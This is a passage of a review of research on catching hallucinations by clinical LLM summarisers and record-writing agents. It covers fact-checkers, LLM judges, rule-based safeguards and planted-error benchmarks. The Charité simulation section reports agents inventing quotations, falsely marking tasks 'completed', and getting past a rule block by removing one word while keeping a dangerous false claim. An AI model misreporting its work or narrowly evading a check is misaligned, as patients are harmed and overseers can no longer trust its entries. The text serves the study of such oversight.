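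VeriFact divides the record in the same way, so similar errors can get into the reference. They could do more damage there because VeriFact instructs its judge to treat the retrieved facts as true. A badly divided note could supply the evidence for a false statement in the summary. The software also cuts text into pieces of about 100 words before dividing it into facts, so a fact may lose a subject or date that appeared in the previous piece.

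Whole sentences avoid these errors, but a sentence with five claims gets only one label, and clinicians agreed less often about sentences than about atomic facts. In physicians' summaries, 19.8% of sentences could not be true or false because they were fragments, instructions or questions. "Found to be supratherapeutic", for example, doesn't identify what was too high. When Llama turned the same summaries into atomic facts, the share fell to 0.4%. This made the text possible to check, but the model had to fill gaps and may have turned some questions into statements.

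VeriFact's higher agreement on sentences doesn't show which unit is better. Sentences held about 2.2 times as much information as atomic facts, so a judge given 50 sentences from the record had far more of it than a judge given 50 atomic facts. A fair test would give both judges the same amount of text. It would also need to use the same model throughout to divide the text, since the models in *FactEHR* produced very different numbers of facts from the same notes.

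### Omissions and errors in the record

VeriFact only checks statements in the summary, so it can't detect omissions. A one-line summary with the patient's age and diagnosis could score 100%. The model-written summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the physicians' versions, and the share of supported statements doesn't measure what the shorter text left out.

Grolleau and colleagues add that VeriFact does not weight facts by their importance to a patient's care, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong detail about nausea. Their own jury of models checks for the key facts, but a physician must list them for every patient.

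Errors in the record are harder to deal with. Clinicians copy old text into new notes, record wrong diagnoses and misunderstand each other. When someone corrects a mistake in a later note, the earlier note usually stays in the record, and the search can still find it. In the invented apixaban case, VeriFact would retrieve both the 5 mg dose and the later, halved one. Each fact carries the date of its note, so the judge could identify the 5 mg dose as outdated, but the Ambien example suggests it wouldn't always do so.

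The record can also contain too little information to check a summary against. For a new patient whose old records are at another hospital, the system would label much of a correct summary "not addressed". The test had a milder form of this problem because MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but not the notes from other wards or from outpatient clinics. The physicians who wrote the original summaries had seen those notes and had spoken to the patients.

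This explains much of the drop in agreement on physicians' summaries. A clinician who edits a model's draft will often add things that are not in the notes, such as the repeat kidney test in the apixaban case. The more the clinician contributes, the more the summary resembles the physicians' texts, on which agreement was about 79% even with the negative labels merged. It therefore seems better for hospitals to check the draft before the clinician edits it, and to treat later additions as new information.

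### Different judges for the same statements

The same Llama model wrote the summaries, divided them and judged them, so correlated errors are likely even though each prompt gave it a different role.

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) is an expanded dataset of verdicts from nine judge models in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, including two small ones with 8 billion parameters. It covers 13,070 statements, slightly fewer than the preprint, and includes the record facts that each judge received. Researchers can use it to check whether a Qwen or Gemma judge catches errors in Llama's summaries that the Llama judge misses, and whether a wrong verdict came from the search or from the judge.

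All the statements come from one Boston hospital, whose notes date from 2001 to 2012, and from summaries by one model that is now old. A newer model would probably make fewer and different errors, which would need new labels.

### Checking how much the writer relied on its source

When an LLM produces a word, it gives different amounts of weight, called attention, to the earlier words in its input and output. *AgenticSum* measures how much attention the model writing the summary gives to the patient's notes and how much it gives to the summary so far. A sentence written with little attention to the notes is more likely to be made up.

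The system has five components. The first shortens the notes by keeping only the sentences with the highest attention scores, and the second writes a draft from those sentences. The third scores each sentence of the draft for attention to the source and also asks an LLM whether the source supports it. The fourth revises the sentences that fail, and the fifth decides whether to continue or stop.

The paper reports consistent improvements over single-pass summaries and other strong baselines on two public datasets, one of hospital discharge summaries and one of structured clinical notes. It compared the outputs with reference summaries and also used an LLM judge and human raters. The comparison with reference summaries is weak evidence about hallucinations, because it rewards resemblance to physicians' summaries, which contain many facts that are missing from the notes.

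The published formula for shortening the notes scores each sentence by adding up all the attention weights within it and dividing by the number of words and the number of attention heads (parallel sets of weights). In a standard model, the weights for each word in each head add up to 1, so the total equals the divisor and every sentence scores 1. The software presumably does something different, because identical scores can't select the important sentences.

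Even if the scores work as intended, shortening the notes can create omissions that no check of the draft's sentences will find.

A simpler limitation of the draft's attention score is that it can be high just because the notes are long. Suppose the notes are 2,000 tokens long and the model spreads its attention evenly over everything before the 100th token of the summary. The notes would receive 2,000/2,099 of the attention, or 95%, even though the model had not focused on any relevant passage. Real models do not spread their attention evenly, but developers can learn little from a high score on a long record unless they know what score to expect by default.

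Attention also can't show whether the model used the right passage or used it correctly. For example, a model that copies the old apixaban dose is relying heavily on the notes, but the dose is still wrong. *AgenticSum* acknowledges that attention does not establish support and adds the second check by an LLM for this reason. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so hospitals could use it with open models but not with most commercial ones.

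### A judge that picks the better summary

Another approach is to have several models write summaries and let a judge choose between them. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) tested this on patients' questions, answers to medical questions and online conversations with doctors. None of these are hospital records, but the judge's task is similar because it compares a summary with its source text.

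Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B wrote the summaries, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each one with a summary by GPT-3.5. Every pair was judged in both orders, and a summary won only if GPT-4 Turbo chose it both times. The order affected the verdict for about 25% of the pairs on average, and for 36% in one dataset of long medical answers.

Four medical experts judged 246 of the Llama pairs. GPT-4 agreed with at least one of them 83% of the time, but a random guess would have done so at least 60% of the time. There were only three possible answers (the first summary, the second or a tie), and all four experts agreed on just 19% of the pairs. On the rest, the experts chose at least two of the three answers between them, so a random guess had at least a two-thirds chance of matching one of them.

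A more useful test measured how often GPT-4 and a fourth expert each agreed with the majority of three other experts. GPT-4 agreed 47% of the time and the fourth expert 45%, so GPT-4 was about as good as an expert at a task on which experts barely agree. More detailed instructions raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority of all four experts from 48% to 52%, but not significantly. OpenBioLLM, which had worsened more answers than it improved in Vladika and colleagues' guideline experiment, also performed worst here, at 38%.

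On the simpler texts, GPT-4's judgments agreed more often with those of people who had no medical training (64%) than with those of the experts (51%). When its judgments differed from the experts', they tended to favor fluent writing or extra detail, while the experts gave more weight to clinical accuracy. A judge with this tendency could rate a well-written hallucination highly.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well the system detected false statements, which they defined as claims that contradict the source or established medical knowledge. Four annotators found such errors in 10 of 100 question summaries and three of 50 conversation summaries. The study reports sensitivities of 65.0% and 83.3%, but each figure averages the share of false summaries the system caught with the share of correct summaries it passed, which was 100%. The results imply that the system caught three of the 10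 false question summaries and two of the three false conversation summaries, missing eight of 13 overall.

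## Simulations of agents that write into medical records

A reader who notices a mistake in a drafted summary can discard it before it has any effect, but some agents can change the medical record itself. In the simulated hospital of *PhysicianBench* (2026), for example, agents can order medicines, tests and referrals, book appointments and send messages to patients.

A false entry in a record can do more harm than a false sentence shown only on a screen, because other clinicians rely on the record and may never learn that a model wrote the entry. If an agent in the invented apixaban case falsely recorded the repeat kidney test as arranged, probably nobody would arrange it, because the task would appear done. The entry could also mislead later checks against the record, such as VeriFact's.

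One remedy is to check each action after the agent proposes it and before the software carries it out.

### The Charité simulation

The most detailed test of such checks comes from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, built a simulated radiology department with synthetic patients and German documents, and ran their main tests in October 2026. Each task required an agent to record a finding and whether anyone had told the referring doctor about it, draft the radiology section for a tumour board, or update the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

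The study used 48 scenarios, 16 for each task. For each scenario, three radiologists agreed on what an agent must, may and must not record. Every scenario had a clean version, and 43 also had a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. In another, a referring doctor described a patient's pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) as "known", although no earlier scan was available. None of these statements gave the agent instructions, so the study tested agents on ordinary untidy records rather than deliberate attacks.

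Six agents each worked through all 91 variants at three levels of safeguard, for a total of 1,638 episodes. Two used proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol), and four used open models (GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B).

The agents entered structured statements, each with a finding, a degree of certainty, a time reference and its sources. An ordinary program could therefore score every saved statement against the radiologists' reference without a language model. The main outcome was the share of episodes with at least one high-severity error, defined as an error that could have an immediate consequence for the patient, such as wrongly ruling out an embolism. This measure is somewhat broader than hallucination because it also covers an agent that reports a task as complete without sending a query the case required.

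### What the rules and the LLM checker inspected

At the lowest level, "permissions only", the software ran standard checks on access rights, data formats and patient identity. The next level added 11 deterministic rules.

Five of the rules deal with sources. Every clinical statement must cite a source that exists in the cited version, is accessible to the agent and belongs to the same patient and examination. The cited version must also be current, unless the agent marks the statement as historical.

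Another five rules deal with claims about status. If an agent claims that a report is final or that the referring doctor can see it, the document's metadata must match. If it claims that something happened, such as a phone call about a finding, the record must contain that event for the same finding or examination. The software rejects any status claim that it has no check for. The last rule limits who can receive a forwarded document.

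These rules can confirm that an agent cited the current report for the right patient, but not that the report supports the statement, because they do not interpret the text of a source.

At the highest level, an LLM checker (Gemma 4 31B, running on the hospital's own server) also reviewed the actions that passed the rules. It checked whether the sources supported the statement's certainty ("possible" or "definite"), any negation and the time reference. It also looked for contradictions between sources and any other lack of support. When an agent forwarded a document or reported a task as complete, the checker also looked for relevant omissions. It received every document the agent could open, so it did not depend on the agent's choice of evidence.

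If the safeguards blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

### One entry from reading to revision

In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to update the follow-up of a lung nodule. A CT report from March described a 12 mm nodule and recommended another scan in three months. The June report gave its size as 17 mm and recommended a biopsy. The misleading document was a later letter from the family doctor, which said that, according to the patient, the nodule was stable.

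The agent spent its first seven steps reading the task's rules, the recommendation, all three documents and the list of recorded events. It then tried to record the nodule as growing but the work-up as "completed". As evidence, it quoted a passage that was not in the June report. A rule flagged the March report as belonging to a different examination, and the LLM checker flagged the invented quotation.

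In its first revision, the agent cited only the June report and quoted it accurately this time, but kept the status "completed". This revision passed the rules, but the LLM checker blocked it because a report that recommends a biopsy contradicts a completed work-up. In the second revision, the agent removed the status and recorded that the nodule had grown and the recommendation had changed. The software saved this entry, which matched the reference.

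The agent had read the misleading letter and correctly ignored it. The error came from its own reading of two accurate reports.

### How many errors the safeguards prevented

The table gives averages across the six agents.

| | Permissions only | Rules | Rules and LLM checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity error, all episodes | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| High-severity error, clean variants | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
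| High-severity error, misleading variants | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Task completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

Together, the two safeguards prevented about a third of the high-severity errors without making the agents less likely to complete their tasks. However, all 1,638 episodes come from the same 48 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 1,638 separate scenarios would be. The 95% confidence interval for the combined safeguards is a reduction of 3.0 to 9.5 percentage points. For the rules alone, it runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so the rules may have had no effect, although a second pooled analysis based on odds did find an effect.

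The pooled analysis was also exploratory. Eminovic and colleagues had planned to analyse each agent separately, and the interval for the effect of an added safeguard included zero for every agent when all its episodes were counted. A few intervals excluded zero when only clean or only misleading variants were counted, but with so many comparisons some would do so by chance.

The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Even with both safeguards, each of the other five agents made such errors in at least 11.5% of episodes. Claude may have had a small advantage, since another Claude model helped draft the scenarios.

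The results also depend on what counts as severe. Sometimes an agent mentioned an open question in its report but never sent the required query. If these cases count as medium rather than high severity, the average rate of high-severity errors drops to 12.0% with permissions only and 8.3% with both safeguards, so adding the second safeguard still reduces it by about a third. The average share of episodes that left an error of any severity in the record falls only from 36% to 31%.

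### Why errors got through

Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that ended in a high-severity error and in 83% of those that did not, so they rarely went wrong because they had missed it. They cited it as a source for 58% of the false high-severity statements they wrote in these variants. MiniMax M3 was an exception and often made its errors without opening the document.

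Better search would probably not have helped much, because the agents had the evidence but gave too much weight to the wrong part of it. In one scenario, a CT report recommended an MRI of a growth on the adrenal gland. A family doctor's letter said that, according to the patient, another clinic had done the MRI and found nothing, but no report was available. The correct response was to leave the follow-up open and ask for the report. With permissions only, four of the six agents made a high-severity error in this scenario, and three still did with both safeguards.

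A statement like this can pass every rule, because the letter exists, is current and concerns the right patient. The LLM checker is meant to recognize that the letter is weak evidence, but it reads the same plausible document as the agent and may misjudge it in the same way. With permissions only, all six agents made a high-severity error in three of the 48 scenarios, and no agent made one in 21.

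Of the high-severity errors, 45% arose when an agent wrote an entry and 55% when it reported the task as complete. None were attributed to document retrieval, partly because the scoring counted only what an agent saved, forwarded or claimed, so a poor search could count only through the entry it led to. The share at completion is more informative, and suggests that software should not close a task solely because an agent reports it complete. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that a person confirm this step.

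### What happened after a block

Most blocks were unnecessary. With rules alone, 71 of 196 blocks (36%) stopped something that would have violated the reference. With both the rules and the LLM checker, 191 of 595 (32%) did. Half of the unnecessary blocks under rules alone came from the rule that rejects any status claim without a defined check, so developers could avoid many of them by defining more checks.

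False alarms did little harm in the simulation because the agent tried again. If a person in a hospital had to review each block, the 595 blocks would require slightly more than one review per task, and two out of three reviews would be unnecessary. Repeated false alarms can also stop useful work. In the collapsed lung scenario, the safeguards wrongly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, and the agent eventually sent a query without saving any summary. This episode was counted as having no high-severity error.

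Of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 (24%) still ended with a high-severity error. In one, an automated alert warned of a possible embolism, and the department's own CT report was still a draft. An outside scan from two days earlier had found no embolism. The agent cited the outside scan and recorded the embolism as "definitely absent" in a final report. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent resubmitted it without the word "final", and it passed both safeguards.

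The rule had found a real fault but missed the dangerous one. An agent can satisfy a narrow objection by fixing only that fault. It might help to have the checker reassess the whole entry after a justified block, or to send the entry to a clinician if its main claim has not changed.

Eminovic and colleagues also repeated the tests of Gemma and Qwen with a stronger LLM checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. High-severity errors occurred in 18.2% of episodes, compared with 16.1% with the original checker, a difference well within chance. Claude had been by far the most reliable agent, but being good at the task did not make it good at stopping other models' errors.

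The researchers take this as a sign that the remaining errors involve misleading content that looks well supported, rather than a weak checker. They may be right, but the test was small, and Claude was also a more lenient checker. Blocks fell from 240 to 135, and justified blocks from 76 to 38. The researchers had validated the instructions with Gemma, and a version written for Claude might have done better.

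### Rules and LLM judges on the same errors

The Charité study never used the LLM checker without the rules, so it can't show which catches more errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared the two kinds of checker on MedAgentBench, a simulated health record with 100 patient profiles. Ghafouri copied correct runs by agents, along with some scripted runs, and planted one error in each of the 416 copies. A rule-based program and six open models then reviewed the runs separately. The table gives the share of errors that the rules caught and the share that a majority of the models caught.

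| Planted error | Rules | Majority of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Value reported that contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
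| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the models caught 97%, because they missed different errors. The rules had no check for wrong codes, which the models detected easily. The models sometimes missed an absent step, which a program can easily check for.

The exception was the error most like a hallucination, a reported value that contradicts the record. For every other type of error, either the rules or the judges caught every case, so the errors that both missed must all have been misreported values. These missed cases were about one in five of the misreported values. Ghafouri reviewed 40 of the "safe" verdicts and found that nine of the explanations acknowledged that the value contradicted the record.

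The models judging the agent's runs needed to see the record's actual responses so they could check reported values against them. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged more than half of the correct runs. Also showing them the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values, perhaps because a confident explanation makes a wrong number look right.

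The 97% detection rate and the one-third reduction at the Charité measure different things. Ghafouri counted an error as caught once a checker flagged it, while Eminovic and colleagues counted what was in the record after the agent had revised its entry. Many of the planted errors were also blatant, and several matched a rule exactly. Because Ghafouri used only correct runs that had already passed the rules, the experiment could not reveal any false alarms from the rules.

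### What code can guarantee

A rule that blocks an action can completely prevent a specific mistake, which no LLM checker can do. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) used language models to draw up safety requirements for MedAgentBench and found that code could enforce 34 of the 57 that applied. They implemented 23 of the 34. Ten others needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the appropriate dose units for each drug, and the benchmark already enforced the remaining one.

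The agent, GPT-5, had all 23 requirements in its instructions. Without the code, it still broke at least one requirement, or could not supply the information needed to check one, in 23% of the tasks. With the code, violations fell to zero and task success rose from 59% to 67%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent did better because it received an explanation whenever the code blocked an action, which let it try a safer action instead of finishing with a wrong one.

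The result is zero because the software rejects every action that breaks a rule. This shows that the rules work, but not that the entries are correct. At the Charité, where the radiologists' reference was independent of the rules, the rules lowered the rate of high-severity errors by only 2.8 percentage points. Hong and colleagues list "no hallucination" among the requirements that code can't enforce, because a program can't tell in general whether a sentence has support.

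### When the record system fails

An agent can also make a false entry because a tool gave it a wrong or unclear response. Suppose it sends an order and the connection times out, so the order may or may not be in the record. If the agent assumes the order failed and resends it, the patient may get two orders. If it assumes the order went through, it may report one that doesn't exist.

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults with small open models. Their safeguard, MedGuard, is a layer of code between the agent and the record. It checks that retrieved results are final and belong to the right patient. If the response to an order is unclear, MedGuard looks for a matching new entry before resending the order.

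In 60 tests, the order went through but the agent received only a timeout. Qwen3 8B created 51 duplicate orders when set to retry automatically, five without any safeguard, and none with MedGuard. Across nine model set-ups, MedGuard raised the share of faulty situations that agents handled correctly by 14 to 47 percentage points. This counts only tasks that the agent could already do when there were no faults.

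But some models also made more forbidden changes to the record, such as duplicate or unnecessary orders. Llama 3.1 8B made them in 174 of the 202 tests that required an action, up from 125. A safeguard that helps an agent finish more actions can also help it finish wrong ones. MedGuard also assumes that new entries are visible immediately. When Zhan and colleagues hid a new entry for a short time, none of the four models they tested succeeded in any of 60 attempts.

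In one set of tasks, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5 9B's successes from 481 to 297 of 732 and its forbidden changes from 12 to none. Successes probably fell because MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent repeated the same invalid request and never placed the order. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation of their own results, that a block helps most when the agent learns what was wrong. Forbidden changes may have fallen simply because the agent completed fewer orders, much as refusals lowered the hallucination rate in Osama and colleagues' test of withdrawn drugs.

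### A fixed gate on history-taking

Rules can also control when an agent moves to the next step. In many systems, a model decides when it has asked a patient enough questions. In *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used ordinary code to make this decision instead.

Their gate uses a standard checklist for taking a history: onset, location, duration, character, what makes the symptom better or worse, whether it spreads, timing and severity. A "nurse" agent labels each question with the topic it covers, and the code ticks the topic off. If the agent tries to move on to the diagnosis too early, the code sends it back with a list of the missing topics.

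The test used 150 cases from medical exam questions, with Llama 3.1 70B and simulated patients. The agent covered an average of 2.4 of the eight topics without the gate and at least 6.4 with it. The average stayed below eight because the interview ended after 15 turns, even if the list was incomplete. The code also marks a topic complete when the agent asks about it, before the patient answers, so a topic counts as complete even if the patient says "I don't know".

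The more thorough history did not improve the diagnosis.

| Set-up | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No gate, one diagnostic run | 38.0% |
| Gate, one diagnostic run | 32.7% |
| Gate, five diagnostic runs | 49.3% |

The drop with the gate alone amounts to eight cases and may be chance. The rise to 49.3% probably has little to do with the gate, because the system pooled the diagnoses from five runs and was scored as correct if any of them was right. Testing five runs without the gate would have separated the two effects, but Srivastava and colleagues did not do this.

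The five runs were also meant to reveal uncertainty. If they disagree, the system flags the case for a "safety supervisor", which is another model. It measures disagreement as

H = −(Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ) / log₂ m

where m is the number of different diagnoses and pⱼ is the share of all the listed diagnoses that are diagnosis j. H runs from 0 to 1, and the system flags a case when it exceeds 0.5.

H measures disagreement well when each run gives a single diagnosis, but here each run can list several. If all five runs list the same three diagnoses, they agree perfectly, yet each diagnosis has a share of one third and H reaches its maximum of 1. The average H in the test was 0.93, so the system would have flagged most cases, and a high H is weak evidence that the runs disagreed.

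Srivastava and colleagues tested the framework without its safety supervisor and measured only whether the diagnosis was right, so their results don't show whether the framework reduces hallucinations, although the paper's title promises this. They found that code can make an agent ask more questions, which instructions alone often failed to do.

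## Planted-error tests of automated checkers

Ghafouri planted every error in the test and so could calculate exact detection rates for agents' errors. Other researchers have used the same method on clinical notes and medical advice. They change only one fact in a text and see whether a checker reacts.

### Why researchers plant errors

Natural hallucinations are often too rare to measure a checker well. Vladika and colleagues, for example, had only about four in their tumour-board answers. Researchers who plant errors can produce hundreds of each type. They also know about every planted error the checker misses, including those a human reviewer would also have missed.

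The unchanged text serves as a control. A checker that flags the version with the planted error and passes the original has probably reacted to the error. A checker that flags both can't tell them apart, but in an ordinary test it would still count as catching the error. When half the texts contain an error, a checker that flags every text has a sensitivity of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67. That score looks respectable even though the checker ignores what the text says.

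Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. When a model hallucinates a statement, it or a similar model will often accept that statement when acting as a checker. Planted errors may be easier to recognise because the model or person who wrote them knew they were wrong. But some researchers keep only the errors that fool other models, which makes the test harder. Researchers also set the error rate, so a checker's precision in these tests is a poor guide to its precision in a hospital.

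### Clinical notes with one wrong sentence

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024) was the first public benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes. It has 3,848 texts, including 488 notes from three US hospital systems. Most of the others come from medical exam questions. Each text is either correct or has one wrong sentence about a diagnosis, a cause of infection, a drug or another part of the patient's care.

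In one example, a person has unusually high activity of an enzyme linked to gout, and the planted error is a diagnosis of homocystinuria, a different metabolic disease. Catching this error requires knowing which disease fits the findings, because comparing the text with a patient's record can't reveal it.

The newest full results are for models from 2025. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 66.9% of the test texts correctly with the benchmark's standard prompt. Two doctors had scored 79.6% and 71.6%. Much stronger models have come out since and would probably do better.

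The prompt made a large difference. Myles and colleagues had a model study examples of right and wrong verdicts and repeatedly rewrite the prompt, which raised GPT-5's accuracy to 78.5%. The small open model Qwen3 32B reached 69.0% with the same method, slightly more than GPT-5 with the standard prompt. The rewriting used only the exam-based texts, but GPT-5's accuracy on hospital notes also rose, from 57.6% to 72.9%, so the improvement was not limited to exam-style text.

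Some MEDEC texts are faulty. *MExAS* (2026) describes a search benchmark that reuses 531 MEDEC texts about diagnoses, causes and organisms. Its developers had to discard 48 of them because those texts refer to a missing figure. They had already left out texts about treatment and management, where the right answer is more open to debate. *MedErrBench* (2026) notes that MEDEC covers only one language and a narrow range of errors.

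### Comparing the false note with the correct one

Accuracy figures like these count each note separately. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) instead paired each note containing an error with its correct version, showed models the two versions separately, and counted how often a model judged both correctly. They tested 15 open models on MEDEC and three similar test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese.

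Gemma 3 4B flagged 94% of the false notes, but also 93% of the correct ones. It was among the top three models on MEDEC by F1 score, yet it classified both versions correctly in only 5.5% of its pairs. The best open model across the four test sets, Qwen 3 32B, scored 28% on this measure. GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti tested only on MEDEC, scored 42.3%.

Thirteen of the 15 open models fell below 25%, the score that coin flips would produce. That doesn't mean they did worse than guessing. The two versions differ by one sentence, so a model tends to give the same verdict on both, which makes it less likely to get both right but also less likely to get both wrong. The share of pairs fully right minus the share fully wrong equals

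sensitivity + specificity − 1

For MedGemma 27B, the difference is 61% + 56% − 100%, or 17 percentage points. It got both versions right in 23% of pairs and, by this formula, both wrong in about 6%. Coin flips would give 25% for each, so the model could tell the versions apart to some extent. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference is about one point, so it was close to guessing.

Zhang and Beheshti also looked at the evidence the models quoted. Among MEDEC pairs where a model flagged both versions, it had quoted the sentence containing the error from the false note in 70% of cases on average. In 38%, it also quoted the matching sentence from the correct note and called it wrong. The models often located the relevant sentence but failed to distinguish the incorrect version from the correct one.

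This suggests dividing the check into two steps, one that finds the doubtful sentence and one that judges it. Zhang and Beheshti proposed this but did not test it. If the second step used the same model with no new information, it would probably make the same mistakes.

### False details that models accept

In the same experiment, models accepted between 6% and 57% of the patient notes that contained a planted error. The models that accepted few of these notes mostly did so by flagging nearly every note, including correct ones. UltraMedical 70B, a medical version of Llama, wrongly flagged only about 27% of the correct notes but accepted 53% of the false ones.

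These models had instructions to look for an error. A model asked only to summarise a note would probably miss more errors. If it copies a false detail from the note into the summary, a check against the note finds the detail supported, as could happen with the misleading letters in the Charité simulation.

Adding a prompt instruction to answer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous did not solve the problem. It changed the share of pairs the models judged correctly by as much as 12.8 percentage points, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The share of notes flagged also varied with the language. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, although the Japanese set also contained a larger share of false notes.

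### False answers chosen to fool models

A model can judge an answer much better when it has the source. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions and answers based on research abstracts and had Qwen2.5 14B write a false version of each answer, similar in length to the true one. Three other models then compared the two versions. The researchers generally kept a false answer only if it convinced at least one of these models, and labelled it "hard" if it convinced all three.

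Without the abstract, GPT-4o detected the false answers best, with an F1 of 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the hard ones. With the abstract, its scores rose to 0.877 and 0.811. The average F1 of the other general-purpose models rose even more, from 0.533 to 0.784. But the models received the exact abstract behind each question, so the higher scores reflect checking after a perfect search.

The scores without the abstract may be too low because the test included the three models that had helped select the false answers, which were chosen partly because these models had mistaken them for correct ones. Allowing a "not sure" verdict raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.795, but the model then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers, so a hospital would have to check the rest some other way.

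In a test with a small Qwen model, incomplete answers were the hardest to catch (54%) and fabricated methods or evidence were the easiest (77%). Fabrications made up 0.5% of the benchmark, so the 77% is based on few examples.

MedHallu also has a flaw that could let a checker separate many of the true answers from the false ones by style, without knowing which are true. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, examined 1,000 of its examples and found that 510 had answers that make sense only alongside the abstract. Most of these answers were true, since more than 85% of the false ones made sense alone.

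### Thirteen kinds of error in medical advice

Farrow and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, then built a larger test of their own. They listed 13 types of error from earlier research and revised the list with clinicians. It includes wrong doses, wrong diagnoses, invented studies, omitted steps and advice that treats an emergency as routine.

The test started with answers from OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks. Two models selected the types of error that would fit each answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then planted one error at a time. Ordinary code checked that each edit was small; a dosage error, for example, could replace at most six tokens. Another model checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and did not make the text read oddly.

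Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one pair, the false version suggested aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection. Aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

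The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. That is hardly more than the 68% expected from two people who each say yes at random 80% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on the type of error. Every reviewer said yes to every dosage error, threshold error and failure to recognise urgency, though there were only nine pairs of each. For invented evidence, reviewers said yes in half of their reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on only two of the nine pairs.

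One of those disagreements was about a false answer that cited an invented registry of hair transplants to support a correct survival figure. A physiotherapist thought the invented registry would not change the patient's treatment, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

### Why checklists miss wrong numbers

The three benchmarks score each answer against a list of criteria written for its question. A grader model checks whether the answer meets each criterion and adds up the points. Farrow and colleagues scored both versions of every answer this way.

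| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | False version scored higher | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Discrimination is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share that tied. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks.

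Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how often the criteria detected the error. A planted error should rarely improve an answer, so the false version's wins in 11.2% of pairs mostly reflect chance variation in the grader's scores. If chance favoured the originals equally often, the criteria detected the error in only about 20% of pairs.

The results varied greatly by type of error. On HealthBench, discrimination was 0.846 for advice that understated urgency, but 0.541 for dosage errors and 0.518 for threshold errors, neither clearly better than chance. A threshold error changes a number that determines whether someone acts, such as the potassium level at which a patient needs emergency care.

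A list of criteria can catch a wrong number only if it contains the right one. Its author doesn't know which drugs, doses and cut-offs an answer will mention, and can't list them all. But they can usually tell from the question whether the patient needs urgent care, and can write a criterion about that.

To test this explanation, Farrow and colleagues had three models judge which criteria were relevant to each planted error. For 88% of the threshold errors and 72% of the dosage errors, the list had no relevant criterion written for that question. The same was true of only 24% of the errors that understated urgency.

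Longer lists of criteria were not much better. When the two versions got different scores, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest HealthBench lists and 68% of the time with the longest. The extra criteria broke ties, but often in favour of the wrong answer.

Detailed criteria helped when whoever wrote them had the relevant source. In a test on 490 MedHallu pairs, GPT-4.1 used either a general list, with criteria such as "medically accurate", or a list written for the specific question with access to the research abstract. Its discrimination on hard answers was 0.641 with the general list and 0.792 with the specific one. For the much smaller Qwen3 14B, discrimination rose from 0.397 to 0.736.

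In clinical workflows, an LLM checker that works through a fixed list is therefore likely to miss unexpected wrong numbers. A developer who chooses between workflows by HealthBench score may also not notice that one gets more doses wrong. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between checklist scores and factual accuracy in answers to questions from a pancreatic cancer helpline, where the errors occurred naturally rather than being planted. Of 22 models, o3 had the highest checklist score, but it made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models.

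### A check that flagged real studies

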